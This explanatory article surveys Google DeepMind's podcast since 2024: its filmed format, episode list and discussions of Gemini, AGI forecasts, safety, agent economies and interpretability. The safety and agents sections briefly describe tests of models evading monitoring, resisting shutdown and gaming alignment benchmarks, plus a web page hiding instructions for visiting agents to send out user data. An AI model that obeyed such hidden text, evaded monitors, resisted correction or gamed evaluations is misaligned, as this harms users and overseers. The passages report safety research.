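# Google DeepMind: The Podcast since the 2023 merger

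## What changed when the podcast came back in 2024?

*Google DeepMind: The Podcast* is an interview series about artificial intelligence (AI). The mathematician Hannah Fry presents it, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissions it and employs most of the guests. This makes it a branded podcast, one that promotes or describes the organisation that commissions and pays for it. The series began in August 2019 as *DeepMind: The Podcast*, ran for two short seasons and stopped after March 2022. It returned on 14 August 2024 with cameras in the studio, and by 24 November 2026 it had added 36 episodes, totalling about 27 hours.

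Fry was already a BBC presenter when the series began. She researches patterns in human behaviour, from shopping and transport to riots, a field close to AI. On 1 January 2025 she moved to a new chair at Cambridge, the first of its kind there, which the university announced in *Hannah Fry joins Cambridge as Professor of the Public Understanding of Mathematics*. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* page still listed her previous post, Professor in the Mathematics of Cities at University College London.

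### The two early seasons

Fildes and Christie (2019) wrote in *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast* that DeepMind made the series because people at science festivals and public talks kept asking its staff what AI is, what it can do and whether it is safe. They had spent twelve months choosing topics with Fry, and they wanted listeners who were curious about AI but had no technical background. They also thought that people talked a lot about the outcomes of AI research but surprisingly little about what researchers do all day. Most of the interviewees were DeepMind's own staff, which Fildes and Christie said was for practical reasons.

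The first four of the eight episodes came out together on 20 August 2019. The rest followed weekly until 17 September, when the season closed with a long interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. A good part of the season was about games. One episode told the story of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and in another Fry played the video game StarCraft II. Other episodes covered neuroscience, robots, medical and environmental uses, and ethics.

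A second season of nine episodes ran from 25 January to 15 March 2022. Fildes, Yousif and colleagues (2022) wrote in *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2* that it drew on more than 30 interviews. The recording took six months, according to the press release in Podnews, *DeepMind launches season two of its chart-topping AI podcast*. One episode, released ten months before OpenAI's ChatGPT, was about large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots.

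Both seasons were like radio documentaries. Fry narrated, visited laboratories, and moved between interviews on one theme. Every episode had three to seven interviewees, except the last of each season, which was an interview with Hassabis.

### The merger and the new name

Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, but it also had a second AI group, Google Brain. On 20 April 2023 it announced that it was combining them as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. The combined laboratory took on Gemini, Google's main family of general-purpose AI models. Google first released Gemini in December 2023, so the podcast's early seasons could not have covered it. By contrast, the 2022 season had already given an episode to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term means a system that can do the range of mental tasks people can, although guests on the podcast define it differently.

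On 20 April 2024, a year to the day after the merger announcement, the podcast still had its old title on Apple Podcasts, and its newest episode was the Hassabis interview from March 2022. By 27 November 2024, the title on Apple included the laboratory's new name, Google DeepMind. The change most likely happened on 14 August 2024, when the first two new episodes came out. Their credits end with "Commissioned by Google DeepMind", where the 2022 credits had "Commissioned by DeepMind". That credit gives the company's name rather than the podcast's title, so the company could have renamed the feed a little before or after.

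DeepMind published a launch post for each of the early seasons, but none is known for 2024. A copy of Google DeepMind's podcast page from September 2025 still has the old title, although a copy from five months earlier has the new one. The site treats the 2024 run as a continuation of the earlier seasons. In June 2025, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* page labeled it "Season 3" and gave a count of twelve episodes and a bonus.

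### From documentary to filmed conversation

The 2019 credits include a specialist in binaural sound, which is recorded with two microphones so that headphone listeners can hear where each noise comes from. The 2022 credits include a sound designer. Both jobs come from documentary radio, as did the people in charge. The Webby Awards' entry for *DeepMind: The Podcast*, which records two nominations, lists the producer Dan Hardoon and the editor David Prest under Whistledown Productions, an independent audio company. It lists the commissioner, Jon Fildes, and the content producer, Emma Yousif, under DeepMind, and Fry as a freelancer.

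*Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, from the podcast's 2024 return, credits a camera director, a video editor, a video studio producer and a video production designer, but nobody for sound design. In 2025 Google DeepMind added a camera and lighting operator. Hardoon stayed on as series producer, Eleni Shaw has written the music for every run since 2019, and the new editor, Rami Tzabar, came from another company, TellTale Studios, so the programme had not simply moved in-house.

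Listeners will notice fewer voices in each episode. Google DeepMind's episode descriptions identify the guests of 33 of the 36 new episodes, and 27 of those are built around one person. (One of the 27, with the researcher David Silver, brings in the Go player Fan Hui for the last five minutes.) The podcast has covered AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, in both formats. The 2022 episode ran for 39 minutes and had seven interviewees, three of them from outside the company: two people from a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases, and a scientist at the University of Portsmouth who studies enzymes. The 2025 episode ran for 47 minutes and had one, John Jumper, who led the work and shared a Nobel Prize for it. Jumper has far more time to explain himself, but the episode doesn't include interviews with people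 who use the tool.

Fry's role changed too. As a narrator, she could define a term, question a claim or add a second opinion between clips, after the interview was over. In a conversation, she has to do this in front of the guest or wait until the end. Several episodes end with a short segment called "Hannah's reflections". According to the published timecodes, it lasts about 75 seconds in the 44-minute episode with the ethicist Iason Gabriel in November 2024, about a minute in the episode with Silver in April 2025, and 40 seconds in the weather episode of September 2026. The timecodes for the three episodes before the weather episode don't list the segment.

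The early episodes were on YouTube too, but as audio. DeepMind's old podcast page has a "Listen on YouTube" link under each, while the newer page has "Watch on YouTube". Video lets a guest show a product working. In December 2024 Fry tried out the language skills of Project Astra, a research prototype of an assistant that responds to what it sees and hears, with Greg Wayne, one of the research directors behind it. In July 2025, in an episode that needs video, Paige Bailey, who works with outside developers, took Fry through a set of Google's AI tools. Fry wrote prompts, tried "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write it) and made her own version of a well-known AI video meme about eating spaghetti. The Gemini 2.0 episode with Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, directs people to YouTube for full-length demonstrations, including unedited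 ones.

The early seasons also had demonstrations, but only in sound. Fry played StarCraft II, met the robots and listened to a synthetic copy of her own voice. Video is a real improvement because the audience can see what she is reacting to. But the change also ended most of the travelling. Apart from one recording at a conference, the new episodes are mostly people sitting and talking.

The episodes also open differently. According to the transcript in Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence*, the Hassabis episode of December 2025 starts with a clip from the middle of the conversation, on whether anything in the universe is beyond computation, before Fry welcomes the audience. Filmed podcasts commonly open this way.

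### How often it appears

The podcast now comes out every year, but episodes within each run are less frequent than they were before. The figures below are calculated from the dates and lengths in Google DeepMind's episode list and, for the newest episodes, its feed.

| Run | Episodes | First to last | Average gap | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | 4 weeks | 4 days | 30 min |
| 2022 | 9 | 7 weeks | 6 days | 35 min |
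| 2024 | 13 | 18 weeks | 11 days | 46 min |
| 2025 | 14 | 36 weeks | 19 days | 44 min |
| 2026, to 24 November | 9 | 37 weeks | 32 days | 45 min |

Episodes have come out less often with each run. There is still more to listen to each year than before, because both the episodes and the runs are longer. The 2025 episodes total about ten hours, nearly twice the length of the 2022 season. Google DeepMind released episodes strictly every two weeks from August to October 2024 and from April to June 2025, but has had no fixed schedule since.

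The 2026 average is a bit misleading because one 15-week gap, between the AlphaGo anniversary episode in March and the next one in late June, accounts for much of it. From 23 June, a new episode appeared every 22 days on average, close to the 2025 rate, and three appeared in November.

The list below covers every episode since the podcast returned, including the bonus episode but not trailers. It counts the two-part cybersecurity interview as two episodes. The total matches Google DeepMind's feed on 11 November 2026, which held 53 items: 17 early episodes, two trailers and 34 new episodes. Two more episodes were still to come that month.

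| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14 Aug 2024 | Demis Hassabis | The boom in AI, chatbots, the road to AGI |
| 14 Aug 2024 | Douglas Eck | AI and creativity |
| 28 Aug 2024 | Anca Dragan | AI safety and alignment |
| 11 Sep 2024 | Jeff Dean | Google's history and Gemini |
| 25 Sep 2024 | Frederic Besse | Training AI agents in video games |
| 9 Oct 2024 | Pushmeet Kohli | AI in science |
| 23 Oct 2024 | Irina Jurenka | AI tutors and teaching |
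| 11 Nov 2024 | Iason Gabriel | Ethics of AI assistants |
| 21 Nov 2024 | Demis Hassabis, Paul Nurse, Jennifer Doudna, John Jumper | AI for Science Forum (bonus) |
| 26 Nov 2024 | Raiza Martin, Steven Johnson | NotebookLM, a research assistant |
| 5 Dec 2024 | Nicklas Lundblad | Regulation |
| 12 Dec 2024 | Oriol Vinyals | Gemini 2.0 and agents |
| 20 Dec 2024 | Greg Wayne | Project Astra |
| 10 Apr 2025 | David Silver, with Fan Hui | Learning from experience instead of human data |
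| 24 Apr 2025 | Murray Shanahan | Consciousness and reasoning |
| 8 May 2025 | Joelle Barral | Healthcare |
| 22 May 2025 | Carolina Parada | Robotics |
| 5 Jun 2025 | Max Jaderberg, Rebecca Paul | Drug design at Isomorphic Labs |
| 19 Jun 2025 | Drew Purves | Nature and environmental data |
| 10 Jul 2025 | Paige Bailey | Trying out AI tools |
| 22 Aug 2025 | Shlomi Fruchter, Jack Parker-Holder | Genie 3, which generates explorable worlds |
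| 9 Oct 2025 | Four Flynn | Cybersecurity, part 1 |
| 16 Oct 2025 | Four Flynn | Cybersecurity, part 2 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Vincent Vanhoucke | Waymo's driverless cars |
| 28 Nov 2025 | John Jumper | AlphaFold |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Shane Legg | The arrival of AGI |
| 16 Dec 2025 | Demis Hassabis | The future of intelligence |
| 10 Mar 2026 | Thore Graepel, Pushmeet Kohli | Ten years since AlphaGo |
| 23 Jun 2026 | Not named in the feed | Large numbers of interacting AI agents |
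| 10 Jul 2026 | Neel Nanda | Interpretability |
| 26 Aug 2026 | Zoubin Ghahramani | Uncertainty in AI |
| 9 Sep 2026 | Peter Battaglia | Weather forecasting |
| 1 Oct 2026 | Not named in the feed | Watermarks for AI output |
| 11 Nov 2026 | Not named in the feed | AlphaGenome 2 |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Gemini and the path to AGI |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Maria Eckstein, Kim Stachenfeld | AI and the brain |

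The gaps in the guest column are recent. Until March 2026 every title included the guest's name or, once, the guests' employer. Since June most titles have included only the topic, and three of the descriptions include no names. A fourth includes only the first name "Neel", which fits Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on reverse-engineering trained models.

### The science and health episodes

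Nine of the 36 new episodes are about science or health. In October 2024 Kohli, who runs the laboratory's science research, surveyed the field, from proteins and new materials to weather and mathematics. A month later Fry interviewed Hassabis at the AI for Science Forum, where Jumper and two other Nobel laureates, the geneticist Paul Nurse and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, took questions from the audience. Barral talked about software that examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, and about models that combine images with other medical information. Jaderberg and Paul work at Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with AI. They explained how AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, which helps chemists look for a drug that will fit its target, and discussed toxicity and the diseases that chemists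 consider "undruggable". Purves talked about the shortage of data about the natural world, and Jumper discussed AlphaFold.

The 2026 episodes are more closely tied to particular releases. Battaglia spent eleven minutes on Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm, before comparing two ways of forecasting. Traditional models calculate future weather from the equations of physics, while AI models learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. He then spent seven minutes on WeatherNext 3, Google DeepMind's newest forecasting model. The AlphaGenome 2 episode also accompanies a model, which predicts how cells read DNA. Eckstein and Stachenfeld, however, are neuroscience researchers who use AI to study the brain, and they had no product to present. Fry had covered the same subject in the first episode, in August 2019, with five interviewees and no cameras.

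## What do the episodes say about Gemini and the path to AGI?

Jeff Dean, then chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, discussed Gemini on the podcast in September 2024. Dean wrote some of the code that turned Google from a startup into a giant. According to Google DeepMind's description, the conversation ranged from those early days and early neural networks to the long-term potential of multimodal models. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of values that are adjusted during training. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video, in one system. It can work directly from the sound of someone's voice, whereas an older voice assistant might use one program to turn speech into text and another to answer the text, which loses the speaker's tone.

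### How Google trains the model

Oriol Vinyals explained the training three months later, in the Gemini 2.0 episode. Google DeepMind's description divides his account into two steps: pre-training, which is imitation, and post-training, which is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward.

In pre-training, the model receives part of a document and predicts the next token, usually a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the network's values to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text roughly as a person might. In post-training, the model writes whole answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Vinyals had used the same order before with AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program he showed Fry in 2019, which first copied human games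 and then improved by playing.

The episode also covered scaling, which means using bigger models, more data and more computing power. Scaling works but gets expensive. In published measurements, a model's prediction error falls by roughly the same fraction each time computing power increases tenfold. According to the episode's description, the other half of the discussion was about the need for new ideas in network design and training.

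Hassabis gave more detail a year later, in the interview transcribed in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025). He said that returns from scaling are diminishing but still far from zero. A new version no longer doubles every benchmark score, as it perhaps did three or four years earlier, but he thought the gains were well worth the money. He estimated that the laboratory's effort was half scaling and half innovation, and thought AGI would probably need both. When discussing the risk of running out of data, he said that models can produce their own in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

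He was promoting a new model at the time, Gemini 3, and contrasting it with other companies' slower progress. Google had reached Gemini 4 by October 2026, and Gemini 2.0, the subject of the Vinyals episode, is long out of date.

Fry also asked Hassabis why Gemini still makes things up, and whether it could attach a confidence score to its answers as AlphaFold does. Hassabis said the model calculates a probability for each token, but that doesn't measure how likely the whole statement is to be true. (A false sentence can consist entirely of likely words.) He wants models to use their thinking time to review a draft answer before giving it, and guessed that they were "only 50% of the way there".

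A November 2024 episode was devoted to NotebookLM, a product built on Gemini. Raiza Martin and Steven Johnson explained the tool, which answers questions about documents that the user uploads and can turn them into a podcast with synthetic hosts.

### Agents and simulated worlds

An agent takes actions towards a goal over several steps, rather than only answering a question as a chatbot does. Games are a convenient place to train one because mistakes there do no harm. In the September 2024 episode *Gaming, Goats & General Intelligence*, Frederic Besse talked about SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows ordinary-language instructions in many video games, whereas AlphaGo only tried to win at Go. SIMA works from the picture on the screen and uses the keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. The goats in the title come from Goat Simulator 3, one of the games it plays.

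Project Astra, the assistant that Greg Wayne brought to the studio in December 2024, applies a similar idea outside games. Google DeepMind's description covers Astra's limitations as well as its strengths, and Fry tested its languages herself. That is better than a promotional clip, but listeners can't learn how often the prototype fails from one test with a research director of the project present.

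Genie 3, the subject of the August 2025 episode with Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, generates the worlds themselves. It produces each frame from the previous frames and the user's latest action. A video generator turns a description into a finished clip that is the same for everyone who plays it, so it can work on the beginning and the end together. Genie 3 can't generate the ending in advance, because the ending depends on choices the user hasn't made yet, such as whether to turn left or right. The world should also stay consistent, so that a house behind the user is still there when they turn round.

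Hassabis told Fry in December 2025 that language contains more information about the world than he had expected. But he thinks it leaves out a lot, such as how objects move in space, the angles of a robot's joints, and smell. In support of systems like Genie, he argues that a model that can generate a realistic world must have captured much of how the world works.

He also gave the best evidence against taking this too far. He said the generated physics looks right to a casual viewer but isn't yet accurate enough for robotics. The laboratory was therefore building a test from school physics experiments, such as rolling balls down tracks, to check whether its models follow Newton's laws of motion. Until they do, realistic-looking output is fairly weak evidence of understanding.

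Accuracy matters because Hassabis wants to train agents in generated worlds. His researchers have put a SIMA agent into a world that Genie generates around it as it moves. The newer SIMA 2 uses Gemini, so a person can give it tasks by talking to it. Hassabis imagined a loop in which the software sets millions of tasks, each a little harder than the last, and the agent learns by solving them. An agent trained in a world with faulty physics would learn the faults, which could be expensive in a robot. Carolina Parada, the laboratory's head of robotics, had been Fry's guest in May 2025. Two months before her episode, the laboratory released Gemini Robotics, a version of Gemini that can control a robot's movements.

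### David Silver's case for learning from experience

Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and he thinks that AI has come to depend too much on imitation. He set out his view in April 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025). The video's notes link to the paper behind it, by Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The argument has three steps:

1. Human data limits what a system can learn from it.
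2. AlphaZero did better without human data.
3. Future systems should therefore learn mainly from experience, meaning data they generate by acting and observing what happens.

For the first step, Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data that can improve a strong model, or soon will. A theorem that nobody has thought of isn't in the data. They also imagine a model trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago, which might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on reasoning from three hundred years ago, which might have explained them in Newton's terms. People got past each view by running experiments, which a model that learns only from text can't do.

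In December 2025, Hassabis told Fry that human knowledge wasn't yet holding the models back. He thought the main problem was that nobody fully knew how to use them reliably.

AlphaZero is the strongest evidence for the second step. It started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), played against itself, and learned from which side won. It beat the best existing programs at all three games, and human players have since adopted some of its strategies.

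Silver also cites Move 37, the most famous move in computer Go. AlphaGo played it in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. That version of AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, so the episode's description is misleading when it groups AlphaGo with AlphaZero as a system that learned without prior human knowledge.

AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also started from proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, it trained on about a hundred thousand of them. It then generated a hundred million more itself using a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

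Of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, only AlphaZero shows a machine doing better with no human examples. The other two show only that a system can start from human examples and then go beyond them. That still supports the case for learning from experience, and it is close to what Hassabis believes. He compared today's models to AlphaGo and said something like AlphaZero could come afterwards.

The kind of feedback matters as much as the source of the data. In much post-training, a person reads the model's answer and rates it. Silver and Sutton compare this to an expert judging a cake by its recipe, when someone could eat the cake and report how it tasted. If the only feedback is the expert's opinion, the model can't learn a better method that the expert fails to appreciate. For example, a professional rating AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked down Move 37.

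The obvious objection is that most of life, unlike a game of Go, doesn't end with a winner, and it's hard to say what number should measure a good lesson or a healthy life. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Fry pointed out in the episode that a system told to minimise your resting heart rate would score very well by getting it to zero.

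Silver replied that the system could choose its own measurements and people could correct the choice. A person states a broad goal, such as getting healthier. The system turns it into a combination of numbers, perhaps heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and learns by trying to improve them. If the person then reports feeling anxious, the system changes the combination. A small amount of human feedback would therefore direct a large amount of learning. This proposal is more cautious than his suggestion to Fry in 2022 that almost any reward might produce intelligence if the environment was complex enough.

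The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't deal with slow results. You can taste a cake the same afternoon, but a new drug or a change to a school's teaching may take years to show whether it worked, so a system would get very few results to learn from. The reply also relies on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Silver told Fry that he didn't claim to have the answers, but Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepted much of the forecast and strongly disagreed that Silver and his co-author know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human wishes.

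Silver has kept making the case for learning from experience. In September 2025 he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine human knowledge does not settle how it can learn for itself, as Physics World reported. Two months later, the abstract for his talk *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025) added a new example, DiscoRL, which discovered reinforcement learning methods that beat those designed by people. In mathematics, AI systems had advanced to Olympiad gold medals by the end of 2025. These impressive results come from areas where a program can check the answer or measure the score. They support Silver's claim about experience but do not show that his method of choosing rewards works for health or teaching.

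### What the leaders mean by AGI, and when they expect it

Guests' dates for AGI are hard to compare until you know what they mean by it. Shane Legg, the co-founder who helped to popularise the term, made this point himself in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). When he talks to people whose forecasts differ from his, he often finds that they are using a different definition. He has three levels:

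- **Minimal AGI** can do at least the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do.
- **Full AGI** can do everything that human minds can, including what an Einstein or a Mozart did.
- **Artificial superintelligence** goes far beyond that. Legg said that every definition of it he had tried had serious problems.

The episode's notes also link to *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper that Legg co-wrote. It ranks systems on a finer scale, by the share of skilled adults they outperform.

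Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system would first attempt thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed, a team would have a month or two to look for any ordinary mental task it couldn't do, and could examine the system's inner workings. Because this test is strict, his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is bolder than the word "minimal" suggests.

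In December 2025 he thought AI systems were well short of this standard, although they were already better than people at languages and general knowledge. They were poor at learning a job over months and at reasoning about pictures. For example, a model might not work out that a car that looks smaller than another is actually bigger but further away. He expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind.

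Legg doesn't expect progress to stop at the human level, and his reason is hardware. A brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can use 200 megawatts, ten million times as much, and its signals can travel at up to the speed of light. Machines therefore have a lot of room to be bigger and faster than brains, but whether that makes them more intelligent depends on the software. Legg added that the understanding of how to build intelligence has to develop too.

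Hassabis has a higher bar than minimal AGI. In August 2024 he told Fry that near-term AI was overhyped and AGI underrated. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* reported both claims. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI came within a decade. By December 2025 his estimate was five to ten years. He wanted a system that performs consistently in all areas, but the models of the time could win Olympiad medals and still get school-level problems wrong. He also thought models needed to keep learning after release.

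Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts differ mostly because they define AGI differently. Legg's 2028 date is for minimal AGI, while Hassabis's range starts at the end of 2030. If minimal AGI does arrive in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, inside Hassabis's range.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's Chief AI Architect and a senior vice president of Google DeepMind, returned to the podcast in November 2026, seven years after his last interview with Fry. According to Google DeepMind's description, they discussed why real-world products are essential to building AGI. The usual argument is that users bring problems that no benchmark contains. Google's *Be in the know of what's next* records that in an earlier conversation about Gemini 3, on another of the company's podcasts, his priorities included following instructions, using software tools and working internationally.

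Hassabis was more ambivalent about products. He originally planned to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and release scientific tools like AlphaFold along the way. He told Fry that the commercial race had brought in money and let the public try AI, but had made rigorous science harder.

Kavukcuoglu and Fry also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at doing the same. DiscoRL is a small step in that direction. If the process speeds up research a lot, AGI could come sooner than Legg and Hassabis forecast in December 2025. Neither of them based his forecast on recursive self-improvement.

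Most of the leaders' forecasts aren't due yet.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, August 2024 | Gemini at the forefront by the next interview, he hoped | Largely met by December 2025 |
| Hassabis, August 2024 | AGI within a decade would not surprise him | Open until 2034 |
| Legg, December 2025 | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 | Not due yet |
| Legg, December 2025 | Full AGI within a decade | Open until 2035 |
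| Hassabis, December 2025 | Impressive, reliable agents in the next couple of years | Partly met |
| Hassabis, December 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Range starts in December 2030 |

The evidence for the first row is Fry's remark that Gemini 3 was leading on a range of benchmarks. Agents that carry out long programming jobs are now ordinary products, so the forecast about agents is on track, although it is harder to judge whether they are "reliable". Legg's 50% forecast will be hard to score even in 2028, because it is compatible with either outcome. It will be easier to check his suggestion that in a few years a company that used to need 100 software engineers might need 20.

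Hassabis also told Fry in 2024 that nobody knew how to design a system that could come up with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He was talking about posing the conjecture rather than proving it.

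## What do the episodes say about safety, ethics and regulation?

Fry interviewed Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, two weeks after the podcast came back. Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024) lists questions including how to make AI work for everyone and how to prevent threats to humanity's survival. Dragan's research gives a reason to study these subjects together, though some critics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now.

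Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves and affects would want or accept. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley imagined a robot whose designer writes a reward for crossing dirt and grass but never thinks about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava. With their method, the robot treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted on the terrain the designer had in mind. Because the designer never considered lava, the robot can't tell whether it is good or bad, and goes around it. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings has a mild version of the literal robot's fault. In a much more capable system that could stop people from correcting it, the same fault could be catastrophic.

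The interviewer Rob Wiblin said most people in AI safety think this will probably happen unless there is a massive effort to prevent it, but his guest Rohin Shah, Dragan's colleague, disputed that. Shah also said that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with others.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The notes to Dragan's episode recommend two documents. One, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, explained what Google DeepMind would do as its models became more dangerous. It set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model that reached one of these levels could cause severe harm unless the company added protections. To get a warning before that happened, the company aimed to test its models every time effective computing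 power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It could then guard the trained model more closely against theft or restrict what users could do with it.

The other document, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), reports tests on the first generation of Gemini. The tests covered persuasion and deception, hacking, a model's ability to reason about itself, and self-proliferation, which means obtaining money and computers and running copies of itself. In one test, the model chatted with a volunteer and tried to get them to click on a suspicious link. The researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

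Both documents are now out of date. Google DeepMind revised the framework in February 2025 and again that September, when it added harmful manipulation and the risk that models might resist being redirected or shut down. A 2025 follow-up to the tests examined whether models could get round monitoring and whether they understood their own situation well enough to try. The models of the time did badly, but that offers little reassurance about current models such as Gemini 4.

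A failed hacking test doesn't show that a model can't hack, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring out the skill. It is harder still to measure whether a model *would* misuse a skill. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring this, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks because training taught them to game the benchmarks. Cotra still thinks outside audits are valuable, but an auditor needs something definite to check. The framework's testing schedule is fairly definite, much more so than a judgment that a model is safe enough.

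### Whose wishes should an assistant follow?

Iason Gabriel's episode, in November 2024, was about the ethics of AI assistants that act for people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which he had published earlier that year with several dozen co-authors, describes alignment as a relationship between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense.

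Suppose you ask an assistant to make sure you can eat out on Friday, wherever you feel like going. It books tables at six restaurants and cancels five of them an hour beforehand. You are delighted and renew your subscription, which pleases the developer. But five restaurants have empty tables, and other people couldn't get a booking. If a million assistants do this, restaurants will start charging deposits, and even the users will be worse off. An assistant that learns only from its user's satisfaction would never detect these harms.

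Human-like behaviour makes such conflicts harder to notice. People tend to trust a system that sounds warm and remembers their problems, and they may tell it more than they would tell a search engine. Some become attached to it, which may be good for a lonely user but also gives the developer influence that the user may not recognise, for example when the assistant recommends a product.

Gabriel and his co-authors also worried about unequal access. If AI assistants negotiate rent, fill in job applications and dispute bills, people without one are at a disadvantage, even if nobody intends to harm them. People with a better assistant may have a similar advantage over people with a cheap one.

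Listing four parties doesn't settle whose interests come first when they conflict, and the developer, one of the four, writes the rules. In a 2020 article, Gabriel proposed looking for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair. He and colleagues later tested one way of finding them in experiments with about 2,500 people. Participants harvested trees in a group where some had much better land than others, and chose a rule for how an AI assistant should help. People who didn't know which land they would get were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst off. This is good evidence that the method changes what people choose, but Google already knows its own position when it writes the rules.

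### What happens when agents deal with each other

In a June 2026 episode, the discussion moved from one assistant to millions. The episode's notes include three recommended papers by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues: *Intelligent AI Delegation*, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*.

The episode spent about seven minutes on delegation. An agent planning a conference might hire a second agent to book rooms, which might hire a third to compare prices. If each step in a ten-step chain has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance. The paper therefore recommends dividing a job into pieces small enough for someone to check, and agreeing in advance who has authority over each piece and who answers for mistakes. The episode also covered traps, such as a web page with hidden text telling any visiting agent to send over the user's data.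 An agent that can't distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's may obey.

Agents that trade with each other form a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies such markets by whether people designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily money and financial shocks pass between them and the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the current path leads to a market that nobody designed and that is wide open to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to people's savings. They would rather people design the market deliberately and limit what passes between the two economies. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same starting budget, which would partly address Gabriel's worry about unequal access, though a more capable agent would still spend its budget better.

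Fry's guests also discussed "cognitive monoculture", the risk that all agents think alike. If three agents each make the wrong decision 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that competing employers who all adopt the same hiring algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment.

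The last topic was the idea that general intelligence could come from a group of systems. No employee can run a whole airline alone, but together they can. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that agents with different skills might similarly reach AGI as a group before any single model does. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) make a similar case for "societies of agents" in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, but they work at or with Google too, so this is not independent support.

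The idea is in tension with the monoculture warning, because a group of near-copies of one model has few complementary skills, and its abilities may come mostly from the model itself. If so, safety researchers would do better to concentrate on that model. But copies can still divide up work, use different tools and check one another, and a group can do harm that testing one member would not reveal. Tomašev and colleagues ask for safeguards on groups as well as on individual models, which makes sense whichever way AGI arrives.

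### Neel Nanda on looking inside a model

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Engineers can see every number in a neural network, but the numbers aren't labelled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) said the field's central hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people could understand, but training doesn't reward making them legible. He compared the work to recovering a program's logic from the compiled file a computer runs.

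The July 2026 episode spent about 17 minutes on techniques, including the sparse autoencoder. While a model reads a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. One number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so looking at them one at a time is little help. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list in a more readable form:

1. It converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", most of them zero.
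2. It tries to rebuild the original activations from those features.
3. Training penalises it both for rebuilding them badly and for using too many features at once.

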